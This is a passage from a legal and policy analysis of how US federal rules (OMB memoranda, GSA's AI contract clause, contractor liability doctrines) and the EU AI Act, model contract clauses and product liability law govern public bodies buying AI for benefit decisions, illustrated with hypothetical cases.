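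The method has weaknesses. Investigators mostly look at suspicious claims, so the agency should add claims that it has chosen at random and checked. The vendor could also run the test on a better-tuned version than the one it later delivers. The agency can avoid this by querying the live service itself. Vought also warns that a vendor may have trained its model on the test data, and encourages agencies to check for this.

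M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate, so the agency must decide whether it can accept a system whose flags are wrong half the time. The impact assessment gives it a baseline by requiring it to compare the AI's expected benefit with its existing process. Such a system may be an improvement if caseworkers' own suspicions prove wrong 70% of the time, but not if they prove wrong 20% of the time.

The assessment must also cover data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and when the agency will reassess the system. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns. An official then signs to accept the risk. The reviewer works for the agency that wants the system, whereas Canada requires outside experts for systems at level II and above. The signature is still a useful addition. In Michigan, where it was unclear whether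 anyone had checked that the system was lawful, a signed assessment would at least have shown which official had accepted the risk.

After launch, agencies must monitor the system, train the people who use it and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency can use its existing appeals process, but that helps only if the process works. Michigan's agency, for example, left most calls about its fraud notices unanswered.

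A person who loses a benefit cannot sue the agency just for skipping the test. Vought states in a footnote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. The claimant would have to show that the agency broke a statute or the Constitution, and could use the missing test at most as evidence, as with a missing assessment in Canada.

### Waivers, pilots and the April 2026 deadline

A chief AI officer can waive any minimum practice for a particular system, but must first explain in writing why following that practice would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work. The officer cannot delegate this decision. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the officer must certify every year that it is still valid.

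Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should still let people opt out where possible and apply the practices where practicable. M-25-21 does not specify how many people a limited pilot may affect, or for how long. Telangana expanded its trial on food cards to most of its programmes. An American agency would have to complete the tests before doing the same, but people could lose benefits during the pilot. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* took a stricter view of trials than M-25-21 does.

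Agencies had until 3 April 2026, a year after the memorandum, to document that their high-impact AI followed the minimum practices. They must safely stop using any that does not. They must also publish a summary of each waiver and each determination that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, or state that they have none.

The number of waivers is a poor measure of compliance. An agency with 20 uses on the presumed list and no waivers may have tested all 20, or it may have tested five and decided that the other 15 were not high-impact. Those determinations are easier to make than waivers, since an official below the chief AI officer can make them and nobody has to recertify them each year. Anyone checking compliance should start with the determinations and ask whether staff reach their own decisions in those 15 cases. The pilots need checking too, because M-25-21 requires agencies to track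 pilot certifications centrally but has no separate rule about publishing them.

### What the buying rules add

On contracts, M-25-21 mostly encourages agencies to record a product's known limits and where its data came from, keep testing it in real conditions, and consider terms that let them monitor its performance. M-25-22 turns much of this into rules for purchases made since the autumn of 2025. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes the two as complementary. Under M-25-22, contracts must prevent government data from being used to train commercial models without the agency's consent, guard against dependence on one vendor, and let the agency keep testing what it bought. For high-impact uses, they must also give the agency what it needs to follow M-25-21's minimum practices. Vendors must tell the agency before adding new AI features.

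OMB's rules sensibly require the agency to do the testing and to negotiate for the means to do it before signing a contract. But M-25-22 binds the agency, not the vendor, so the vendor owes only what its contract contains. If the agency forgets to ask for test access, only the agency is in violation.

In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 to carry out a July 2025 executive order. In the order, President Donald Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order also told agencies to make vendors pay to decommission a model if they violated the contract terms on these principles and did not fix the violation.

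M-26-04 covers what a model writes, while M-25-21 covers how an agency's use of AI affects people. For example, a chatbot could answer every political question neutrally and still give a disabled claimant the wrong appeal deadline.

### How the clause changed

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) required contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage federal contracts, to insert the clause in contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The clause also covered AI that a contractor used to do the work, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* reports that GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing contracts on the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of standing contracts,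 and gave the public two weeks to comment.

The draft clause followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", the company that makes the Claude models. One term, which seemed to anticipate similar disputes, would have barred an AI system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the vendor's discretionary policies. This would have given agencies more control over what they bought, but a refusal can also be a safeguard, for instance when someone asks a model for a medical judgment it cannot make reliably.

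After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of the schedule, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

The second draft, published on 17 June, covered only language models that process government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* notes that GSA had dropped the term about refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions: vendors could keep trade secrets out of required documentation, the draft capped their liability for decommissioning, and they would get written notice and time to fix a problem before the government terminated a contract for cause. But the law firm PilieroMazza considered the remaining duties "far more detailed and enforceable".

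Vendors still objected to how far up the supply chain the duties went. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that the duties would reach developers and integrators who might have no contract with the government. The trade group PSC (2026) called this unworkable for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A contractor can use such a model without contacting its developer, so it has no opportunity to make the developer accept any terms. BSA, which represents software companies, warned that the draft would limit federal access to the newest AI products. According to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw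 the rule.

GSA issued the final text of the clause in late September in memorandum RGO-2026-01. The memorandum is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its published regulations for a whole group of contracts before formally changing them. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is to follow, so the text may change again.

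*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes from June. The duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia had asked. Most references to the "unbiased AI principles" are gone. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when people ask it for facts.

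Critics were relieved but not satisfied. The government can still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less room than before. Their concern also matters for testing, because a vendor that can measure how often its model gets a benefit rule wrong still cannot measure compliance with a standard that each administration may define differently.

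### Whom the final clause reaches

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. This includes chatbots, AI agents and document tools, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause does not cover a fraud score or face recognition program that contains no language model, so it would not have covered the software in Telangana or South Wales.

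The clause also usually leaves out AI that a contractor uses internally. If an American agency hired Deloitte for a report like the Australian one that cited invented books, the clause would not apply to the citation tools unless the contracting officer had named them. The March draft would probably have covered them. GSA's change spares contractors from reporting every use of an everyday tool, but it drops a protection that Australia now writes into its consultancy contracts.

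Where the clause does apply, it overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements, including those that a user accepts by clicking a button. Without it, an employee who installs a chatbot might agree to let the vendor train on government records. Terms that do not conflict with the clause remain in force. These may well include a vendor's general liability cap, since the clause barely addresses who pays for harm to the public.

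Whether the flow-down rule covers a company depends on whether it handles the agency's data. Suppose a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers for a benefits agency. The hosting company that stores the claimants' files is a subcontractor and may have to accept the clause. The model's developer never sees the files, so it has no obligations to the agency under the clause, even if a weakness in the model causes the errors. The developer is the company most likely to know of that weakness, but it is still beyond the agency's accountability horizon, the limit of what the agency can find out about the supply chain.

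### Firm duties and efforts

The wording of each duty determines what the agency would have to prove. An agency can prove from the dates alone that a contractor missed a seven-day notice deadline, but to prove a breach of a duty to use "reasonable efforts", it has to show that the contractor could reasonably have done more. American courts have not drawn a consistent line between "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts", although the second sounds more demanding. The table draws on the accounts by Wiley, Will and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

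| Event or task | What the contractor owes | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| A model change does material harm to performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards | Notice within 7 calendar days of identifying it | Firm |
| The contractor materially violates the clause | Notice within 72 hours | Firm |
| The contractor replaces a model | Access to the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Reasonable efforts |
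| Another company retires the model | Notice within 5 business days of hearing about it | Firm |
| Another company retires the model | Access to the successor as soon as it is available | Best efforts |
| The government runs its own benchmarks | Tools and interfaces for testing the system in use | Best efforts |
| The contractor chooses and oversees subcontractors | Checks on their suitability | Best efforts |
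| The contract ends | Deletion of government data and custom models, with a written record | Firm |

The seven days start when the contractor identifies a harmful change, which may be long after the change itself. Suppose a vendor updates a model on 1 March, and the new version wrongly recommends refusing an extra 2% of benefit claims. The vendor notices on 21 March and tells the agency on 28 March, within the deadline. If the agency handles 400 claims a day and follows the recommendations, about 216 more people will have been wrongly refused by then. A vendor that never tests its updates may never identify a harmful change, and so may never have to give notice. It would be better for the agency to require notice before each update, as M-25-22 already does for new AI features, and to test the new version on its own cases.

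When the contractor does give notice, it must explain the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and any negative effects it found. The agency could use that information to work out which decisions to reopen.

Access to a successor model is meant to give the agency time for such tests. For 30 days it could send the same claims to both models and compare the answers. But a contractor that offers only ten days, because running two models is expensive, has not necessarily broken the contract. Many contractors also do not control the timetable. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November. A contractor that heard the same day and took the full five business days to notify its agency would do so by 7 October, leaving 54 days. That is enough for a careful comparison if the successor is available at once and the agency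 already has its test cases. If neither is true, the agency may have to switch models before it can test the new one.

The right to run benchmarks is probably the clause's most valuable term for people outside government. The agency can test the system as its own staff use it, with its own settings and documents, which is much closer to the field trials in South Wales than to a vendor's demonstration. The clause does not require the agency to run these tests, but it provides some of the access needed for the testing that M-25-21 requires for high-impact uses. If an official has classed a use as not high-impact, the agency may never use the right.

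For AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, the contractor must also provide a summary of the actions, sources and model choices that the system recorded. Zava notes that the clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary could still settle a dispute about a wrong decision. If it shows that an agent opened another person's file, the agency knows that the error was in matching records and has evidence to show the claimant.

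The government can suspend use of a model "at any time". In June, it could suspend use only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. Suspension is the strongest of these powers because the agency can act without first proving a breach, and each day of delay may mean more wrong decisions, but it protects only people whose cases are decided afterward.

### The cap on a $4 million order

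After a termination for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's payment towards decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. According to a summary by the policy site PRIA, the June draft imposed this liability when a contractor failed to remedy violations of the Unbiased AI Principles, and it left the percentage for the contracting officer to fill in. The payment therefore originated in a rule about ideological neutrality and is poorly suited to the losses in most of the earlier cases.

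In a hypothetical case, an agency places a $4 million order for a language model that reads disability claims and recommends decisions. The model gets worse, the contractor fails to fix it, and the agency terminates the order for cause. Moving the files out, deleting copies and reconnecting the old software costs $1.6 million. The contractor pays up to the $1 million cap, and the agency pays the remaining $600,000.

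The 2,000 people affected have each lost $1,500 in benefits, a total of $3 million that the agency owes them in any case. The agency also spends $800,000 rechecking 40,000 files. Some of the 2,000 have fallen behind on rent or gone without medicine, at a cost of perhaps $2 million that nobody has agreed to cover. The contractor's $1 million pays only for decommissioning, so none of it goes towards these sums.

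The agency could try to recover the $800,000 as damages for breach of contract, since the cap covers only decommissioning. But under the government's standard terms for commercial products, the vendor is not liable for consequential damages from defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. A vendor would argue that the cost of rechecking files counts as consequential damages. An agency that wants to be able to recover such costs should therefore ask for a warranty on error rates before it places the order.

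Australia's template for AI cloud services favors the buyer more. If the parties leave its cap blank, the seller's liability on a $4 million contract is limited to $12 million, and that limit applies to a wide range of losses from the seller's negligence or breach. The American cap is a percentage of the order, so it is lower for smaller orders. On a $200,000 order for a chatbot, a contractor would pay at most $50,000 for decommissioning, even if the chatbot had misinformed as many people as the larger system.

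### When a contractor can say it followed orders

People harmed by a federal system might try to sue the contractor directly. They generally could not use Section 1983, the law claimants used against Michigan's vendors, because it applies to those acting under state authority. They would need another ground, such as negligence, and the contractor might respond that it followed the government's instructions.

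That defence comes from the Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* A company building dikes for the government on the Missouri River had washed away part of a family's land. The court held that the company was not liable for carrying out the government's instructions, provided Congress could validly authorise the work. A contractor that goes beyond its instructions loses this protection. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had told a marketing company to send recruitment texts only to people who had agreed to receive them. The company's subcontractor also texted people who had not agreed, and the Supreme Court refused to shield the marketing company.

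An AI vendor's defence may depend on who made the choice that caused the harm. If an agency instructs the vendor to have a chatbot tell claimants they have 30 days to appeal when the law gives them 60, the vendor can point to that instruction, although it would still have to show that the agency had valid authority to give it. If the agency asked only for a chatbot that answers benefit questions and the model generated the wrong deadline, the vendor has no such instruction to point to. The more freedom a vendor has over how its model works, the weaker this defence becomes.

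In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court created a related defence for the design of military equipment. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Courts disagree about whether the defence extends to civilian products.

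Even if it does, a language model fits it badly. An agency can approve the dimensions of a hatch, but it rarely approves a model's training data or the billions of numbers that produce its answers. The condition about warnings could matter more. A vendor that did not disclose a known weakness would not meet it, while one that promptly sent GSA's seven-day notice would have written proof of its warning. If the agency then kept using the model, the notice might help the vendor in court and hurt the agency.

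In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that a contractor that loses a *Yearsley* argument before trial must wait until the end of the case to appeal, because *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. Detainees at an immigration detention centre in Colorado alleged that GEO, the private company that runs it, had forced them to clean without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and had paid them a dollar a day for other work. GEO argued that it was carrying out its government contract, but the trial judge found that the contract had not directed the policies in dispute. The Supreme Court did not decide whether GEO had broken the law.

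The ruling makes it harder for federal contractors to delay a claim. Michigan's officials twice took their immunity arguments to the Sixth Circuit before any trial, but a federal AI vendor relying on *Yearsley* will generally have to hand over documents and, if the judge lets the claim proceed, face trial before it can appeal on that point. For someone harmed by a bad model, those documents may be the first evidence of what the vendor knew and what the agency ordered.

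If the defence succeeds, the claimant may have nobody to sue for damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes contractors' negligence and many policy choices, possibly including the decision to buy a system or set a threshold. A court can still order an agency to reconsider a benefit that it wrongly refused. The agency would then owe the missed payments, but the claimant would probably not be compensated for an eviction or untreated illness that resulted.

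## European Union: duties divided between the provider and the public body

US federal policy requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act assigns most of that work to the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The Act calls the public body that uses the system the "deployer". Both have binding duties when the system is high-risk, but the Act does not require either to compensate people the system harms. Those people must claim under national law, data protection law or a new directive on defective products.

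Suppose a city pays €600,000 for a machine-learning system that reads applications for housing support and recommends whether to grant, refuse or investigate each one.

### Which benefit systems are high-risk

Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they include evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The city's system clearly qualifies. *Essential Services*, a page of examples from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, also classifies as high-risk a tool that only flags applications for signs of fraud before a caseworker takes over. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. An American official, by contrast, could argue that such a flag is not "a principal basis" for the decision.

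Tools that translate an application or summarise a medical report for a caseworker are exempt from the high-risk classification, as long as their output does not settle the claim. A chatbot that looks up an applicant's age is also exempt, but one that advises the caseworker on how the law applies to that applicant is high-risk.

The provider decides whether its own product qualifies for an exemption. Before the Act was final, Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that companies could game such a self-assessment to avoid the stricter duties. The final Act gives some protection by requiring the provider to write down its reasoning before the sale, show it to national authorities on request, and register the product in an EU database. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the short summary of the provider's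 reasons from the database entry, so the public can see which exemption a company claimed but not why. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification were open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

Like Australia's policy, the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, so programs that only follow fixed rules, such as MiDAS, TEDS and Robodebt, are probably outside it. The boundary is less clear for "expert systems", which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. The 2026 amendments list these among the types of AI that outside assessors may be qualified to check.

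### What the provider must do before the sale

Article 16 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to make sure that a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements. The provider starts with risk management, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as caseworkers accepting every recommendation without reading the file. It reduces the risks where it can, then tests the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

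The provider must train and test the model on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the model will be used to assess and, as far as possible, free of errors. If the training files came from a city where almost everyone had a steady job, the model might give wrong results for people with seasonal work, and the provider would have to look for that gap in the data.

The provider must also prepare technical documentation that lets an authority check compliance. It must build in automatic logging and design the system so that caseworkers can understand, override and stop it. In its instructions, the provider must tell the city how accurate the system is and where it is known to fail. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum figure.

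The provider of a benefits system then carries out the conformity assessment itself, formally checking that the system meets these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies an internal procedure without a notified body, the independent organisation that assesses some other products. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

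No one outside the company has to repeat its tests, so the CE mark on the city's system is the vendor's own statement that the system complies. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal did not accept that South Wales Police could rely on a statement from NEC alone, although it was applying a different law. A buyer who wants independent evidence has to arrange it.

Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises) or common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need an outside assessment, which a public authority carries out if the buyer is a police force. The Commission can later require outside assessment for benefits systems too, if self-assessment proves inadequate and there are enough assessors.

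### What the city must do

Most of the city's duties under the European Commission's *Article 26* concern using the system properly. The city must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in their cases. It must also register its use of the system and cannot use one that the provider has not registered.

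The city must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Suppose the instructions put the error rate for recommended refusals at 3%, but the city rechecks 500 refusals by hand and finds 40 errors, or 8%. If it has reason to think that people's rights are at risk, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which regulates such products. But the Act does not expressly require the city to draw that sample, or to measure accuracy before the first real claim. If the provider's instructions are vague about monitoring, the city might follow them and still miss the problem.

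The main thing the city must do before use is a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, it must describe:

- the procedure in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

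Done properly, this would probably have exposed the flaw in Dana Hall's case, because the same document would have described the procedure and listed the harms.

The city sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval. Unlike Canada's scored questionnaire, the assessment does not assign the system a level that triggers further safeguards. The city may rely on an assessment that it or the provider has already done in a similar case. This saves work, but a provider cannot know whether this city stops payments before or after it hears from the claimant.

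In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies. They also focus on intersectionality, the way characteristics such as race and sex combine. In the British tests of Cognitec's software, false matches were far more common for Black women than for Black men. A city that lists "women" and "ethnic minorities" as separate groups could overlook such a result.

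The European Commission's *Recital 96* explains that the assessment also covers private organisations that provide public services, such as a company that runs home care for the city. The 2026 amendments let all of them refer to sections of a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the content. The amendments also allow a deployer, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias, but do not require it to check.

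### When the city becomes the provider

According to RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, the Act's definition of a provider includes a public authority that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions custom software and uses it this way therefore has the provider's duties from the start, even if it did not intend to take them on.

The European Commission's *Article 25* adds three ways for the buyer of an existing product to become its provider:

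- **Rebranding.** The city puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A contract can leave the provider's duties with the vendor.
- **Substantial modification.** The city changes the system in a way that the vendor's original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance. Retraining the model on local claims might qualify.
- **Repurposing.** The city takes a system that was not high-risk and uses it for a high-risk task. It might, for example, have a general office chatbot judge who is eligible for housing support.

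The city must then do everything the vendor would have done, including risk management, technical documentation and its own conformity assessment. It also keeps its duties as deployer. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help. The 2026 amendments specify that it must supply adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the city technical access for testing. A vendor that refuses can now be fined.

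However, a vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppose the office chatbot's terms prohibit its use for eligibility decisions, and a team leader uses it for them anyway. The city is arguably the provider of a high-risk system, but it has no right under this rule to the documents it needs for an assessment. The Act separately requires a written agreement with a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system, but a vendor that has banned this use is unlikely to sign one, so the city would have to stop using the chatbot for eligibility decisions.

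Rules on staff use of chatbots therefore matter as much as the tender. A city could negotiate a large contract carefully and still become a provider through the way its staff use a tool that came with its office software.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

In early December 2026, the city does not have to do any of this. The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, which include benefits, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the amendments moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay applies to the provider's technical requirements and to the city's duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment.

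The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is a fair argument, since a company cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. The argument is weaker for the impact assessment, because a city does not need a technical standard to describe who might lose their rent money.

A high-risk system that was on the market before the new date in December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the amendments, this grace period applies to the model of system, not to each copy. If the vendor sells its first copy in November 2027 and the city buys an identical one in March 2028, neither copy has to comply until August 2030. A person whom the system wrongly refuses in 2029 could find that nobody had carried out the assessments. The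 grace period also gives vendors a reason to make at least one sale before December 2027.

The Act's bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025. A duty on staff knowledge of AI took effect at the same time, but the amendments weakened it. Organisations now have to support their staff to learn about AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Whether to fine a city

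A company that breaks its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. A city that fails to monitor a benefits system could therefore be fined in one country but not in another.

The case against fining a city is that its residents pay. A €500,000 fine could come out of the budget for the services the claimant needs, and the money would go to another part of the state. But a city that can't be fined risks less than its vendor. The difference is largest when the city has repurposed a product, because the provider's duties then pass from a company that authorities can fine to a public body that may be exempt. Authorities can still order the city to stop using the system, which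 would protect future claimants better than a fine.

If a company builds the benefits system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the company and the national authority supervises the city. A national authority that suspects the company of breaking the rules must ask the AI Office to act, and may wait up to four months to hear whether the office will.

### The duties as contract terms

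A city can make many of these duties binding before the Act does by writing them into its contract. It can use the wording in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). According to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, the clauses appeared on 5 March 2025 and are not binding. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also include a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. The parties can also apply the high-risk version to an algorithmic system that does not count as AI under the Act, such as a program with fixed rules.

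| Subject | What the supplier must do | What the city must add or pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before delivery against thresholds set in advance, and in the city's own environment if asked | The required level of accuracy, which the template leaves blank |
| Information | Hand over technical documentation with signed test reports and accuracy for relevant groups | An optional term for explaining individual decisions, which includes access to source code |
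| Logs | Keep those under its control and hand them over when the contract ends | An optional term for access in real time |
| Audit | Cooperate with an audit once a year or after a substantial modification | The auditor's costs, and the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach |
| Correction | Correct any failure to comply immediately, and repair defects found in an audit by the city's deadline | Any fixed payment for delay |
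| Impact assessment | Help with it, if the city includes this optional term | The assessment itself |

The right to a test in the city's own environment is perhaps the most useful term, because it fills a gap in the Act. The city could supply 1,000 old claims that experienced staff have already checked and see how the system handles them before any applicant depends on it. The city should take just as much care when filling in the blank for accuracy. A system could be 95% accurate and still refuse half of all eligible applicants, if eligible applicants were a small enough share of the total. The city should therefore set separate limits for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and for each group it is worried about.

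A supplier that substantially modifies the system must repeat the conformity assessment and update the documentation. The American clause on language models requires notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change. The European term does more to prevent harm if the supplier recognises a change as substantial, but it might not recognise a small update that worsens decisions as such. The city should therefore also ask for notice of every update.

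The model clauses contain no general rule on damages and no liability cap, so the city has to rely on the main contract and national contract law to recover its losses. Suppose the city allows 3% of recommended refusals to be wrong, and an audit finds 8%. The supplier must repair the system, but the city has spent €250,000 rechecking files. If the main contract lets the city recover this cost but caps liability at €200,000, the city bears the other €50,000, or the full €250,000 if the contract excludes such costs.

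The supplier must indemnify the city against claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". This probably doesn't cover an applicant's claim that the city wrongly refused her a benefit, and whether it covers a discrimination claim is arguable. A city that wants cover for either type of claim should name it in the contract.

### Suing the company over a defective product

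A person refused a benefit is not a party to the contract between the public body and the provider. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives some injured people a claim against the provider whether or not it was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. The new directive expressly covers software, including software used over the internet.

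A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. A company cannot avoid liability on the ground that a defect arose after the sale if an update under the company's control caused the defect.

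A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, although the court must protect the company's trade secrets. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

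Disclosure may not be enough for an applicant who receives thousands of pages of test data that she cannot interpret. If that complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, as well as the financial losses that follow from any of these. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses that data privately. It sets no cap on total compensation.

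Elena, an invented applicant, is entitled to €400 a month in housing support. The system wrongly recommends refusal, the caseworker agrees, and five months pass before she wins her appeal. By then she has missed €2,000 and paid €300 in loan interest. Like Dana, she cannot recover any of this from the vendor under the directive, because her loss is purely financial.

If the refusal made her ill and a doctor diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for the illness and the resulting lost wages. She would still have to link her illness to the software. The vendor would probably argue that selling a benefits calculator involves no promise about anyone's health, so a wrong recommendation is not a safety defect. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

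A physical injury fits the directive better. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a system that allocates limited hours of home care. Suppose such a system treats a blank medical field as no need for help at night. Jan, who is 82, loses his night visits, falls on the way to the bathroom and breaks his hip. He can ask for the vendor's test results to see whether the vendor tested the system on incomplete files. If he proves his claim or a presumption applies, the vendor must compensate him for extra care and other losses, and for pain where national law allows.

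A city employee approved the new schedule, but that would not reduce what the vendor owes Jan, because the directive makes the vendor liable in full even if someone else's act contributed to the damage. The vendor could then seek a contribution from the city under national law.

The delay to the AI Act makes Jan's claim harder. A breach of the Act's requirements could help him establish that the system was defective, since those requirements are meant to protect health and safety. But if the grace period covers the system, the vendor does not have to meet them until August 2030. Until then, Jan would need another presumption or direct proof of the defect.

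### The withdrawn directive and national law

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law for cases like Elena's, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault. A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the defendant had broken certain duties, the court could also have presumed that this fault led to the system's output. For a deployer, those duties included monitoring the system as instructed and suspending it when necessary.

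In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Under the proposal, national law would still have determined which losses counted, so Elena would not have gained a new right to compensation. But where national law compensated financial loss, it would have been easier for her to prove that the city's failure to monitor the system had led to her being refused.

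She would ordinarily appeal the city's decision, which can win her the missing €2,000. To recover the interest, she must rely on national law on the liability of public bodies, which differs between countries. In Germany, the public body is liable if one of its officials intentionally or negligently broke a duty owed to the claimant. She loses the claim if she carelessly failed to appeal in time and an appeal could have prevented the loss. The city might argue that its caseworker was not negligent in trusting a system with a CE mark. That argument would be less convincing if the provider had told caseworkers in its instructions to check missing income records and he had not done so.

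EU law also makes public bodies liable for some breaches of EU rules. The rule must give rights to individuals, and the breach must be sufficiently serious and must have directly caused the loss. It is unclear how many of the AI Act's duties meet the first condition. In *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that limits on air pollution did not give individuals a right to compensation from the state. A city could argue that the duty to monitor an AI system likewise protects the public in general. The Act does give individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but failure to provide one seldom causes the person's financial loss.

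Data protection law may be more useful to Elena. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation for financial and other harm that a breach of its rules has caused them. If the system refused her because it had attached another person's wages to her file, she could argue that the city had failed to keep her data accurate. She would claim from the city, which could then recover the money from the vendor, because the model clauses require the vendor to cover data protection claims arising from the city's use of the system. If the data was right but the model scored her badly, her claim would be harder to make.

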